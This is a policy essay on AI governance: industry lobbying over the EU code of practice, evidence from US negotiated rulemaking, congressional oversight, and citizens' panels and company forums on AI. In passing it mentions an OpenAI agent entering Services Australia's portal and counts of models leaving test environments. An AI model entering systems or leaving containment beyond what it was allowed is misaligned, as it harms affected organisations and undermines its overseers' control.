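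Companies also had leverage because the Commission wanted their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the final text existed. In the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that some officials had come to treat signatures as the measure of success. They say that leading American companies received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version near the end. Nemitz knows the Commission well as a former director there, but he and Oueslati were campaigning for a stricter code. The episode closely fits Shapiro's warning that seeking agreement gives power to whoever can withhold it.

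The Commission had a stronger bargaining position than it seemed to realize. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that a company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show that its own methods work as well as the code's, which is expensive. The Commission could also have given the code general validity without any signatures. It could have relied on this mild penalty default instead of changing the code's wording to get companies to sign.

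Campaigners had to choose whether to stay in the process or leave, the same choice that Young's activist and democrat argued about. Reporters Without Borders left. Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, though one told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let officials "rubber stamp" the result. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

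Pressure from elected politicians may have won back some protections. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, said that he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final code, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing by the end of July, according to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, but Meta still refused.

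*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, proposes giving ordinary people a real share of power over AI rules. It uses three tests from the political scientist Julien Talpin for whether power is shared: people must hold part of the authority to decide, have some power over the agenda, and take part regularly over months or years. Most of the EU's participants met only the third test.

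### What American agencies learned from negotiating rules

American agencies have tried a more formal kind of early access, called negotiated rulemaking, since 1983. Before proposing a rule, an agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and seeks consensus, which means unanimity unless all the members agree to a lower threshold. The agency then normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal and invites comments from everyone else.

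Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) checked both claims in *Assessing Consensus*. By the end of 1996, agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, out of more than 47,000 rules. He focused mostly on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had completed 12 of the 35.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
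| Average time to finish | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Average time, counting three unfinished rules | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all EPA rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

An earlier estimate that negotiation saved 11 months relied on only four rules, which turned out to have been completed unusually quickly. Negotiation also took more of the participants' time while it lasted.

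The figures on lawsuits surprised people because officials, scholars and journalists had said for years that opponents challenged 80 per cent of EPA rules in court. Coglianese traced this number to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. The number appears repeatedly in the legislative history of the act that endorsed negotiated rulemaking. Congress had adopted the procedure partly to reduce lawsuits that nobody had counted, although the court records were available.

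Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would happen about one time in five. But a federal review had claimed that negotiation cut the rate to 20 per cent. If that were right, six or more challenges would happen only about one time in 50. Coglianese's evidence against the promised reduction is therefore fairly strong.

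The EPA's rule on cleaner petrol shows how an agreement can break down. The agency brought together car makers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups, and the press praised the deal they reached. Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco had sued over a plan to publish information about individual refiners. A group of tanker-lorry companies also sued. It had no seat on the negotiating committee, and the rule made its members liable if the fuel they carried fell below the standard. Venezuela and Brazil then won a case against part of the rule at the World Trade Organization.

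If developers and an American agency negotiated an AI rule, they would also leave out some of the parties it affects. Services Australia, for example, would not have taken part in the negotiations, even though an OpenAI agent entered its portal.

A rulemaking procedure can be judged by its participants' experience as well as by lawsuits and delays. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) draws on Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin's study of people who took part in EPA rulemaking. Participants in negotiated rulemaking said they learned more, were more satisfied, and thought the resulting rules were better than did participants in ordinary rulemaking. The agency appeared equally responsive to outside groups under both procedures, so Freeman and Langbein doubt that the higher satisfaction conceals capture, or control of the agency by the industry it regulates.

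The finding on learning is the most encouraging for AI rules, since the regulator's main problem is a lack of facts. But the study measured legitimacy by whether participants accepted the rule, and the lorry companies did not take part. Smaller and poorer groups also found it harder to participate and felt the lack of resources. Freeman and Langbein saw no sign that this gave richer groups undue influence over the results. But Langbein later reported in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (2002) that both procedures produced unequal outcomes and that negotiated rules might be the more unequal. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* notes that researchers still disagree about the effects and about how to measure them.

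### Measuring the quality of a debate

Political scientists can score the debates directly. The best-known method is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published in 2003. Coders read a transcript and score each speech that makes a demand. They record whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully she connected the demand to a reason, and whether she appealed to the common good. They also score her respect for other groups and for counterarguments, and note whether she offered a compromise.

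Jürg Steiner and colleagues used the index in 2004 to compare debates in the German, Swiss, British and American legislatures. Politicians tended to show more respect in private but to give fuller justifications in public, which complicates Chambers's case for closed sessions.

The index doesn't measure whether a speaker's factual claims are true, which matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a developer's witness opposes a 24-hour reporting deadline. She says her engineers need three days to read the records, so the deadline would produce false reports and send hospitals looking for intruders who were never there. She would score well even if her engineers needed only three hours, because she gave a reason, linked it to her demand and appealed to the common good. To measure deliberation when one side holds most of the information, coders would also have to record which factual claims the witness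 supported with evidence the committee could check.

Other researchers code written comments and compare them with the final rule. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined 40 little-noticed American rules and found that businesses had sent more than half of the comments. Agencies were also more likely to move in the direction businesses wanted. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. They found that before the agency published its proposals for public comment, industry had more than 100 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

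### Useful advice or capture?

Developers argue that early access produces rules that work. The cleaner petrol rule offers some support, since the oil company Amerada Hess noticed that the EPA had set two inconsistent limits on fuel, and the agency admitted the mistake. Anthropic's letter about SB 1047 also made specific suggestions that legislators could assess. When the EU's code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (AI Data & Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies are probably more willing to follow a rule written by people who understood their business.

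However, Amerada Hess made its case in a court filing and Anthropic in a published letter. Neither company needed a private meeting, and opponents could answer both documents. Early access also doesn't guarantee that an industry will spot problems early. Chemical companies spent months negotiating a rule on leaking equipment but overlooked a problem with compressors, which the EPA had to fix after the companies sued.

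Claims that a rule is unworkable also have a poor record. Nemitz and Oueslati describe companies that complain first and comply later. Google once said it couldn't handle requests to remove search results under European privacy law, and it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Car makers have repeatedly said the same about emission limits. These examples were chosen to make a point, and some rules are unworkable, but the examples are a good reason to ask for evidence when a company says it can't comply.

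The opposing case is that industry uses its access to capture the process. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people make this accusation too easily. They want accusers to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved from it towards the industry's interests and that the industry intended and caused the move.

The EU's change on discrimination partly meets this standard. Two companies asked for it, and the text moved closer to what they wanted. But it is uncertain whether their papers caused this, and people disagree about whether a code on the most capable models should cover discrimination at all. The changes to SB 1047 meet the standard less well. Anthropic wanted them and got them, but it published its reasons, and parts of the industry still strongly opposed the amended bill.

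In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and nine information management. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies use each tactic. Agenda-setting is still a reasonable concern, because a company that keeps a question off the agenda never has to produce evidence on it.

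OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry as a whole was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. These figures show how much companies care about the rules, but they are weak evidence of whether the companies got what they wanted. They also don't capture what may be the companies' biggest advantage, which is that officials sometimes have to ask them for information that nobody else has.

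### Congress after the November election

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control the new Congress by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The poll result gives legislators a reason to act but little guidance on what rules to write, since a voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill may have no view on how to test a frontier model.

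Members of Congress are already arguing about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own committees' authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer, who organised the 2023 forums. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the proposal.

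The committee leaders have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they also have a respectable argument. If several committees can question a developer, it has to satisfy all of them, and one may notice what another missed. But each committee has to learn the subject from the beginning, and a company can give slightly different accounts to committees that don't compare notes. A single committee could hire specialist staff, keep sensitive records in one secure place and track what each company told it over time. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on its powers, because special panels in the House often can't send bills to the floor.

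Congress concentrated its expertise in this way in 1946, when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee a highly secret technology. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which is close to what legislators now want from AI developers. The committee's members became experts, but they also became strong supporters of nuclear power, and critics accused them of promoting the industry they were supposed to oversee. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. A joint committee on AI could run the same risk, especially if it heard mostly from developers in closed session. Fixed terms for its members and a duty to publish the reasons for its decisions would reduce that risk.

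The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began in November with 26 House members, seven of them Republicans (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). One of its chairs, George Whitesides, says it will refine bills and respond quickly to serious incidents by having developers, independent experts and officials brief members. Involving both parties and outside experts is an improvement on hearing from a company alone. But a caucus can't issue a subpoena, so after an incident it would depend on what the developer was willing to tell it.

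The committees will be able to compel testimony from January, but their promised investigations cover chip exports, data centres, government surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry as well as AI developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned within two weeks in November, amid a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Two committees scheduled hearings with him for early December. A scandal like that is much easier to follow on television than a dispute about test records, and the same members and staff have to find time for both.

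## What happens when randomly chosen citizens deliberate on AI?

Members of Congress divide their attention between AI and their other responsibilities. Citizens in a mini-public can spend several days on one subject, and they have no donors or committee seats to protect. But they usually start out knowing less than a legislator, and they can't make a company answer their questions. Their influence therefore depends heavily on the organisation that sets their question and receives their answer.

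### From the lottery to the reply

Suppose a parliament wants 60 citizens to advise it on how quickly AI developers should report incidents. The organisers write to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 400 people volunteer. Of these, 280 (70 per cent) have university degrees, compared with 40 per cent of the country's adults. To match the country, the organisers draw 24 names from the graduates and 36 from the other 120 volunteers. Each graduate then has about a 9 per cent chance of a place, and each of the other volunteers has a 30 per cent chance. A computer can balance age, sex and region at the same time.

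Stratification corrects only for the traits the organisers measure. If a fifth of the population is enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are three times as likely to volunteer as other people, they will make up 43 per cent of the volunteers. Balancing the panel by age and sex would probably leave most of that excess. The organisers could also ask volunteers what they think of AI and balance the panel on that.

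The citizens then hear evidence and question witnesses. They talk mostly in small groups with a facilitator and meet regularly as a full group.

In a citizens' panel or assembly, the members write recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, participants rate proposals the organisers drafted, both before and after the discussion. A panel can come up with an idea its sponsor never considered, while a poll gives a more precise measure of how opinions changed.

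Afterwards, the sponsor should reply, ideally by publicly answering each recommendation and explaining any it rejects. Without a reply, the participants can't tell whether anyone used their work.

### The Belgian panel

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its foreign ministry brought 60 randomly selected Belgians to Brussels for three weekends. The organisers matched the panel to the population as far as they could but gave extra weight to people aged 24 or under, according to OIDP's *beEU Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The ministry asked the citizens how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years.

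The panel adopted nine broad messages. In the message on work, it asked for AI to help people without replacing them, and in another it called deepfakes a serious risk for people and democracy (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). Hendrik Van De Velde, who coordinated the Belgian presidency, said the messages would help shape the EU's strategic agenda for AI, according to Press Club Brussels.

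It's hard to find a decision that the panel changed. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, 11 weeks before the panel first met, so the citizens could not influence its main provisions. EU leaders adopted the strategic agenda in June 2024, but it is so general that it could agree with the panel's recommendations without having been influenced by them. AGE Platform Europe reports that Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said at the closing event that AI had great potential but "we should ensure we leave no one behind", which she could have said in response to almost any set of recommendations.

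Petit and Oleart (2026) make a more serious complaint in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. After attending all three weekends, they concluded that the panel was "citizenwashing", in which an institution uses citizens to make its existing policy look democratic. In its questions, the ministry assumed that AI would go on developing, so the panel had no obvious place to argue that some of that development should stop. When one participant asked why a session on military AI hadn't mentioned Israel, a moderator interrupted and called on someone else. The organisers also changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion, because they thought participants had become too critical of AI.

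Changing the experts because of what participants had begun to think is a serious fault, whatever the motive. The broader claim, that the panel's design produced conclusions friendly to big technology companies, is harder to establish. Petit and Oleart point out that the panel favoured private investment and European competitiveness, as EU policy does, but 60 Belgians might have favoured those things under any design. Testing this would require giving a second panel different questions and witnesses and comparing the results. Petit and Oleart were also able to follow only the French-speaking working groups, though they heard the Dutch speakers in full sessions.

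### The European panels

The European Commission has run its own citizens' panels since 2022. A 2023 panel dealt with virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces that Meta was then promoting as the metaverse. Petit and Oleart observed this panel too. Its 150 members produced 23 recommendations, only one of which mentioned binding legislation. In the last working session, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. When the Commission published its strategy that July, it cited the recommendations mainly where they supported its arguments.

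A later panel, part of a project that began in September 2026, also had about 150 members and made 23 recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, and a lottery among interested people decided who would go to Brussels. This method reaches people who would never join an online survey panel. Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* describes three weekends of work with interpreters for 24 languages. Missions Publiques, a French consultancy, designed and ran the sessions with a German partner, and had also helped organise the Belgian panel and the one on virtual worlds.

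The citizens deliberated on the resilience of democracy, and AI was one theme alongside media literacy, social cohesion and preparation for crises. The Brussels Times reports that they asked for reliable information, safer online spaces and more transparent political decisions. They handed their proposals to Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen. The Commission made only the weak commitment that the proposals would inform its work, and it is too early to say whether they will.

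An earlier panel suggests that citizens' recommendations are more likely to have a real effect when officials have already promised a policy and need proposals for it. The European Commission had already promised a strategy on fairness between generations when 150 Europeans adopted recommendations on the subject in November 2025. By March 2026, it had developed a strategy based on those recommendations, according to Bürgerrat's *Treating all generations fairly* (2026). An observer from a German foundation wrote in FRFG's *Reflections from the European Citizens' Panel on Intergenerational Fairness* that this panel, unlike earlier ones, had "a concrete policy destination from the start".

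Taiwan's government may have acted on citizens' views about AI. In March 2024 its digital ministry and Stanford University held a deliberative poll of about 450 people on using AI to keep online information reliable. Audrey Tang, then the minister, has credited the poll with helping to produce a law, passed that July, that makes platforms verify their advertisers. Tang had an interest in the poll's success, and the government already wanted to stop fraudulent advertisements. Still, the poll addressed a problem that the government could legislate on within months, which neither the Belgian panel nor the European one did.

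### Forums that AI companies sponsor

In May 2024, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) surveyed deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. Companies often describe such work as democratising AI, a phrase they also use for giving more people access to their products. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two goals can conflict, because a public with a real say might choose to restrict access.

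Meta has sponsored the largest forums. In 2022 it asked Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run a discussion of bullying and harassment in virtual reality with 6,300 people. In October 2023 the lab held a weekend forum on how AI chatbots should treat their users, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants met by video in small groups, where an automated moderator managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had kept quiet. The groups chose questions for a panel of experts, and participants rated proposals, including some on whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with a chatbot.

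Participants turned against letting chatbots use someone's past conversations without that person's knowledge. In three of the four countries, support grew for allowing it if users knew and could delete the conversations. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain. A company that sells AI would welcome that result. But Chang and colleagues compared participants with a control group only on the proposals, so it isn't clear how much of the rise the forum caused.

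Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a later forum on the same subject with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports that the lab and Meta asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about AI glasses and other wearable devices in November 2025.

That month the lab also held a joint forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to agents doing medical and financial tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. A second forum, with more companies,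 was due in 2026.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports these findings but names no product that Meta changed because of them. The forum may still have helped the companies that took part, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the main frontier developers, were not among its six sponsors and had made no commitment to consider its findings.

In 2023 OpenAI gave grants to ten outside teams to experiment with ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems. The programme produced prototypes and no single public verdict. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people about the document that describes how its models should behave, and had revised some passages as a result. The survey had a more direct effect than most forums have been shown to have, but it involved no deliberation.

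Anthropic went furthest in using what people said. In October 2023 it published the results of Collective Constitutional AI, a project with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans used the online tool Polis to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the wording slightly and trained an experimental model on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. Anthropic described the clause as being about understanding, and being accessible to, people with disabilities.

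Polis lets people vote on one another's statements but not reply to them. A participant could learn that most people rejected her principle but not why, so the project had less of the exchange of reasons that defines deliberation than a Stanford forum does. It still changed a product, though only by one clause, which suggests that the quality of a discussion may have little to do with its effect on a company.

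### Laws and frontier risks

Few of these forums dealt with the rules that legislators are now writing for developers. The closest is probably a deliberative poll from October 2025, which asked people about provisions of the AI law that Colorado has since replaced. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of companies that make or use it. The law covered algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a flat, rather than general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

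In Switzerland, 40 residents of the French-speaking region spent four days deliberating on AI in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals. University researchers organised the assembly and also surveyed 734 people in the region, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). University sponsorship removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a university can't put the proposals into effect, so the assembly still needed someone in government to take them up.

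Project Save the World, a civil-society group, held an inquiry into the risks of AI. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) reports that the inquiry's members studied and deliberated for five weeks, then agreed on their recommendations by consensus. The first is that legislators should stop data centres from taking water and energy that people and ecosystems need. The published recommendations don't mention choosing members by lottery, and people who join an inquiry into AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. Legislators can use the group's arguments but shouldn't treat its consensus as a sign of what the public would think.

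A panel on frontier risk would face questions that people can't answer from their experience as users. Almost anyone can say whether they would mind a stranger filming them with AI glasses. But to decide whether a company should be allowed to run an unreleased model on its own computers, they would need to know what the model can do and what has gone wrong so far.

### Did the discussion change people's minds?

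People's opinions can change between two surveys for reasons that have nothing to do with a forum. They may read the news, or think harder about a question because someone has asked it. Researchers therefore also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, and calculate

effect = (participants' change) − (control group's change)

Chang and colleagues compared participants in the 2023 forum with a control group of 1,108 people on 36 proposals in four countries, which gave 144 results. They found 30 statistically significant effects, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore probably changed some opinions, though most moved no more than they did in the control group. The largest effect was in Brazil, where support for using past conversations without telling the user fell 1.15 points on a ten-point scale relative to the control group.

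Some of the other effects look weaker. In Germany, deliberation appears to have raised support by 0.45 points for a proposal to let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without telling the other person. But the German participants' average rating fell slightly, by about 0.11. The effect is positive because support in the control group fell by 0.57 over the same period. Something may have turned Germans against the idea that month, and the forum may have kept its participants from changing their minds as much. It is at least as likely that the control group's answers shifted by chance.

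The two groups also differed from the beginning. German participants rated the idea that chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country 0.70 points lower than the control group did. The largest German effect was a rise of 1.01 points on the same proposal, so some of that rise could be an unusual group drifting back towards ordinary opinion.

Recruitment may explain such differences. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people who had already signed up for its online survey panels, and about a third said they were interested in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 39 per cent took part. In the control group, 74 per cent completed the final survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the two groups that finished were probably less alike than the two groups the organisers had formed.

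Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and say that they apply to each country's whole population, but the forum seems to have attracted people who were already interested in AI, which this weighting doesn't correct for. In their data, 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum. Four months later, the Pew Research Center found that only 23 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions were slightly different, but that can hardly account for such a gap.

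Other deliberative polls on AI also had control groups, with about 1,000 people in the five-country forum and 340 in the poll on Colorado's law. The contents list of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) report on wearables includes a control-group comparison. The public summaries of the six-company forum give no control-group figures, so readers can't tell how much of the new openness to riskier agents came from the discussion.

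Petit and Oleart mention no control group for the Belgian panel, and one would have served little purpose because the citizens were writing messages, not rating fixed proposals. Panels that small also measure opinion poorly, so their arguments are more useful than their vote counts. If exactly half of Belgians supported a proposal, even a perfectly random sample of 60 could easily show support anywhere from 37 to 63 per cent.

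In the 2023 forum, the researchers surveyed people just before and just after the discussion, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted. The best evidence on this comes from a 2019 event on other subjects, where Stanford researchers brought more than 500 American voters together to discuss issues such as immigration and healthcare, then surveyed them again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that participants still voted differently from a control group. They attribute this mainly to a greater interest in politics, which is different from keeping a particular view.

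Views on AI may fade faster, or may need to be revised sooner. Someone who formed a careful opinion of chatbots in October 2023 was judging systems that could do much less than those of 2026. A legislator who quotes the forum's results today should treat them as a record of opinion about an earlier technology.

### Asking questions without seeing documents

Participants in the Stanford forums and the Belgian panel could question experts. None of the published accounts describes participants having the power to demand a company's documents, or a legislature ready to demand them on their behalf.

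This lack of information matters less for some questions than for others. Participants in the 2023 forum didn't need Meta's files to decide that a chatbot shouldn't secretly use old conversations, because that was a judgment about privacy and they knew their own wishes as well as any engineer did. But they would have needed the files to learn whether a company really erases a conversation when the user deletes it. Someone who accepts the use of old conversations because users can delete them is relying on something she can't check.

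Facts of this kind come up constantly in rules about frontier developers. A panel that heard a developer's engineer oppose a 24-hour reporting deadline could ask follow-up questions but couldn't check how long her team's last ten investigations took. After a thoughtful and polite discussion, it might recommend 72 hours simply because no one else in the room had any figures.

The Stanford lab provides balanced briefing material and competing experts, but these would help only if one of the experts had seen the records. For a question like the deadline, a parliamentary committee could get the records first and give the citizens the relevant parts. Until then, a panel without access could at least make its advice conditional, for example by recommending a 24-hour deadline unless developers publish evidence that they need longer, which would leave the burden of proof with the companies.

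### How much power did the citizens have?

Ovadya and colleagues propose grading these exercises by how much of a decision the sponsor has handed over. They modelled their Democracy Levels on the scale for self-driving cars, in which the driver gives up control step by step. Their example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
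|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Citizens make recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision | The citizens' rules apply unless the company changes or vetoes them under a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as the planned release of a model, triggers a binding process |
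| 5 | Governs its own use | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

The Belgian and European panels and the Stanford forums all belong at level 1, since the sponsors chose the subject and could ignore the answer. The panel on fairness between generations was also at level 1, although the Commission had committed to using the results, so sponsors' commitments can vary widely within that level. Anthropic's project is harder to place. The company used the public's principles almost as written for its experimental model, which resembles level 2, but picked one clause for the model it released, which is level 1.

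Level 2 would already be a considerable change. A company would have to state in advance the grounds on which it could reject the citizens' rules, and any rejection would be visible, so the company could no longer quietly ignore them.

The level doesn't measure how important the decision was. Most people would rather advise on whether to release a dangerous model (level 1) than cast a binding vote on whether a chatbot may tell rude jokes (level 3). Ovadya and colleagues therefore record the scope of the authority separately.

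They also grade the process on qualities such as whether participants were representative and informed, whether the sponsor can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. They warn that moving to a higher level too early could bind people to a badly made decision. This warning applies especially where developers hold most of the facts. If 60 citizens made a binding rule using evidence a developer had selected, the developer would regain much of the power it had formally given away.

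Two of the framework's 14 authors worked for Meta, and Ovadya advised OpenAI's grant programme. The scale places both companies' projects near the bottom, so it doesn't obviously favour either one. But a company could use the scale to advertise a move from level 0 to level 1 as progress towards democracy while governments were considering rules it would have to obey.

### Do company forums distract from regulation?

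Critics questioned the first projects as soon as they appeared. In 2023 an opinion article in Democracy Technologies asked whether OpenAI's grants were meant to distract from the need for quick regulation. The company was asking the public for rules while lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act. Its suggested questions also left out the subjects critics attacked it for most, including transparency, copyright and its use of resources. The article compared this to an oil company funding a public process on how to regulate oil.

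OpenAI had already described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation of AI by governments" in its call for applications. The organisers of other forums say much the same. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) argues that companies privately make decisions affecting millions of people, and that public discussion can show companies what their own staff have missed. Siu, who helps run the Stanford lab, also concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to encourage public deliberation more systematically.

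When outsiders organise these forums, companies have less control over them than over ordinary market research. According to Democracy Technologies, the Collective Intelligence Project kept editorial control of Anthropic's consultation, and Meta had to agree in advance that Stanford could publish the results whatever they were. In the same article, Ovadya calls "a permanent form of democracy washing" the biggest risk but adds that governments could do it too, which seems fair given the Belgian panel.

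Critics who say that forums distract from regulation need an example of a legislature that delayed or weakened a rule because a company had consulted the public, and they haven't produced one. California and the EU both adopted rules for frontier developers while these forums were running, and the companies that resisted those rules did so mainly through lobbying and published letters.

The organisers' reply that forums complement regulation is also only partly right. A forum does so if it settles matters that the law sensibly leaves open, such as how a chatbot should behave with a lonely user. The forums on chatbots, glasses and agents did this, but they did little to complement rules on testing, incident reports or internal deployment, because the companies didn't ask about these. In DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz lists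 this control of the agenda among the main limits of company forums, along with their purely advisory role. She considers the forums useful building blocks but doubts that an organisation can commission its own democratic oversight.

Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped design Ireland's citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that an independent body should set the agenda and decide the questions. A developer that wanted to disprove the charge could accept that condition for a subject it would rather avoid. For example, it might let such a body ask citizens whether developers should publish how many times their models have left a test environment. The developer would give the citizens its own figures and promise a written answer by a fixed date.

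## Who should brief the people who deliberate?

Even when an independent body sets a fair question for a citizens' panel, the choice of witnesses can affect the panel's answer. Suppose the organiser of a panel on reporting deadlines invites a developer's engineer, a consultant who used to work with her, and a professor whose laboratory depends on computing time that the developer donates. All three honestly believe that a company needs three days to find out what happened, and the citizens recommend a 72-hour deadline. Nobody has broken a rule of fair discussion, but if the third witness had been the head of security at a hospital that learned of an intruder three days late, the panel might have recommended a 24-hour deadline.

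Whoever writes the briefing paper has similar influence. Even a paper with no errors can sway readers by putting the consequences of false alarms on its first page and those of late warnings in an appendix.

### Letting citizens choose the witnesses

One remedy is to let the citizens choose the witnesses. South Australia tried this in 2016, when a jury of about 350 people considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. Stakeholders advised the organisers on witnesses, and the jurors made selections. InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reports that an organiser then noticed that the jurors wanted to understand the economic modelling behind the project but hadn't selected a witness who could explain it. They had also left gaps on regulation and the effects of radiation on health.

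Two thirds of the jury rejected the project because they found the economic case unconvincing and saw no clear Aboriginal consent. Supporters blamed the witness list. An opinion article in InDaily (2016) complained of a bloc of economists opposed to the project, and said the lead author of the business case attended only because the organisers stepped in. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, from an outlet that serves the nuclear industry, also alleged bias. It cited a poll of 4,016 people in which 42.2 per cent supported further investigation and 36.8 per cent opposed it. The complaint had some basis, since an economist who testified to an earlier, smaller jury wrote on a University of Adelaide blog that he was invited mainly because of his newspaper columns against the dump. The board overseeing the consultation also raised issues about witnesses, according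 to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016).

Different witnesses might not have changed the verdict. The objection about consent didn't depend on economists. A minority of jurors blamed recruitment instead, because the organisers had announced the question before asking for volunteers and so attracted opponents. But the losing side had a plausible reason to dismiss the result, which matters for a body that can only advise.

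newDemocracy's *Choosing Expert Speakers* (2017), from an Australian foundation that runs citizens' juries, warns that people tend to pick experts who confirm what they already think. They may also choose too early, before they know what they don't know. The foundation suggests giving them basic information first. That helps, though somebody has to write the basic information. Members of an AI panel won't ask for a specialist on internal deployment if nobody has told them that companies use unreleased models.

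### How much do experts sway a panel?

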